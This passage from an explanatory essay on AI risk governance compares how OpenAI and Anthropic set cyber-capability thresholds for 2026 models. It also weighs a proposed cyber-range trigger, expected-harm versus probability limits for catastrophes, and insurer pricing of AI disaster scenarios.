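- have a plausible cause that testers can simulate;
- be devastating in scale;
- be impossible at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI;
- take effect immediately or be impossible to remedy.

The third criterion builds a baseline into the definition, which most of the legal thresholds lack. The first criterion is practical, but it excludes any danger that nobody knows how to simulate, however bad it would be. Meta does list some of these dangers as subjects for research.

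It makes sense to start from outcomes, but doing so doesn't supply the missing numbers. Meta doesn't say how large a "significant" financial loss is, and one of its scenarios could consist of criminals holding a single company to ransom. The most precise figure in the software example, a month of expert work, measures the difficulty of the attack rather than the harm it does.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

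In April 2026, two companies released models with similar hacking ability, but only one company had a threshold to apply. Anterola and colleagues use the two releases as a case study.

OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber ability. In its framework, a model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. As it had committed to do for models with this rating, OpenAI added safeguards, opened a separate access programme for trusted users and published the test results.

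Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview two weeks earlier. It did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the cyber range The Last Ones, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it also met OpenAI's definition of "High". But Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. An earlier version had listed cyberattacks as a possible danger and called the exact threshold unclear, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. The July version has no cyber threshold either.

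A company can still be cautious without a threshold. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a release in November because its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for a more capable model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. The decision was costly and probably good. But it depended on whether the company was satisfied, so an outsider couldn't have predicted it or checked whether Anthropic had met its standard.

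OpenAI's published levels made its next step easier to follow. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Deciding that an ability can't be ruled out is still a judgement, but this standard puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe.

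### A common trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose that every company, at a minimum, require extra safeguards for any model that has ever completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones within 100 million tokens. Both April models would have triggered this rule. No model before 2026 had completed the range, and the researchers argue that a line between no completions and some is harder to dispute than a line at a completion rate of, say, 5%. The rule would be the lowest of several, with stricter ones for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into hardened networks.

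To avoid a result that depends on one lucky run, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This extra condition changes nothing, because with their method the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

Whether a model triggers the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering it in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The token budget matters too, because models were still improving at 100 million tokens, so one that fails at that limit might succeed for an attacker willing to spend more. Anterola and colleagues recognise both problems and would set the number of attempts and the budget in advance. This would make results comparable between companies, though the chosen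 values might still be wrong.

Newer models far exceed this trigger. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy, the much harder range, in every finished run, so they would very likely complete The Last Ones too. The rule would put them in the same class as the much weaker GPT-5.5. It would still work as a minimum, since it would require every leading company to have safeguards, but nobody could use it to decide when those safeguards need to be stronger.

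The Zero Energy range could serve as the next trigger. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated "High", failed it, so the range separates the models at roughly the same point as OpenAI's own levels. But three models from one company are a small sample.

It would probably not last long as a trigger either, because it can't measure further progress once a model always succeeds. Anthropic had the same difficulty with other tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's August report as saying that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Regulators who adopt a fixed test would need a harder one ready before models pass the first.

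### When the worst outcomes dominate

Many of these proposals would limit expected harm. Expected harm is convenient because analysts can add it up across attacks and compare it with the cost of safeguards. But a limit on expected deaths can lead to a different decision from a limit on the probability of a very deadly attack.

Suppose a model creates three dangers. Each year there is a 50% chance of an attack that kills 100 people, a 5% chance of one that kills 1,000, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills a million. These contribute 50, 50 and 100 expected deaths, or 200 a year in total. One regulator allows at most 150 expected deaths a year. Another allows at most a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people or more. The table applies both limits to this set of dangers and three variations of it.

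| Version of the risk | Expected deaths a year (limit 150) | Yearly chance of at least 10,000 deaths (limit 1 in 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 200, over the limit | 1 in 10,000, within the limit |
| Safeguards stop both smaller attacks | 100, within | 1 in 10,000, within |
| The largest attack kills 10 million | 1,100, over | 1 in 10,000, within |
| The largest attack kills 20,000, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 | 120, within | 1 in 1,000, over |

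In the second row, the company meets the limit on expected deaths without making a catastrophe any less likely. This saves 100 lives a year on average, but it's an odd result for a policy meant to prevent catastrophes. The third row shows the opposite weakness in a limit on the probability of 10,000 deaths, which can be met whether the worst attack kills one million people or ten million.

Setting probability limits for several death tolls at once would fix this. Dutch planners have long used a curve of such limits for hazardous industrial sites, with a slope that requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely. If the second regulator used the same slope, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 50 million, and the risk as first described would far exceed it. Whether society should be that much more averse to large disasters is a moral question.

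Limits on each person's risk are a poor substitute. Britain's limit for nuclear plants, 1 in 10,000 a year, would allow 800,000 deaths a year if applied to everyone on Earth. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year from AI-assisted epidemics works out to a risk of 1.5 in a million per person, close to what the British regulators call broadly acceptable. Measuring risk per person also treats 12,000 unrelated deaths every year the same as an epidemic that kills 1.2 million people once a century.

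Probability limits also have a statistical advantage. On the terrorism curves with the heaviest tails, expected deaths depend on the maximum death toll the analyst assumes, but the probability of exceeding 100,000 deaths is well defined, though still hard to estimate.

For a policy about catastrophes, limits on the probability of reaching each of several death tolls seem better than a limit on expected harm, which is more useful for deciding which safeguards are worth their cost. Either kind of limit also has to cover the whole industry. If ten companies each create a separate 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster, the combined chance is about 1 in 500, even though every company is within its own limit.

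### Having insurers price the scenarios

Most of these estimates come from AI companies or researchers, but insurers could also provide them. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Carpenter also co-wrote *Dark Speculation*, which recommends inventing catastrophic scenarios systematically.

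The model for this is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after September 11 to share very large losses between insurers and the government. The Treasury collects data from insurers under the program. If it did the same for AI, it could combine the data to see whether one attack would bankrupt several insurers at once.

The main objection, that insurers have no loss data, applies more to probability than to severity. Insurers price car insurance from millions of crashes, but no AI-assisted catastrophe has ever happened. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms for up to $1 million each, and the government describes an attack that ruins 5% of them. The insurer can work out from its own contracts that it would owe up to $500 million. To set a fair premium, it also needs to know how likely the attack is. The expected annual cost is $5 million if the chance is 1 in 100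 a year and $500,000 if it is 1 in 1,000, and the insurer can't tell from its records which is closer.

The exercise could therefore give regulators better severity figures for specific scenarios, which most of the company frameworks lack. But it would leave the likelihoods about as uncertain as they are now.

The totals would also cover only what insurers expect to pay. After NotPetya, some insurers refused claims, arguing that the attack was an act of war. An AI-assisted epidemic would kill many people with no life insurance, and those deaths would add nothing to the insurers' estimate.
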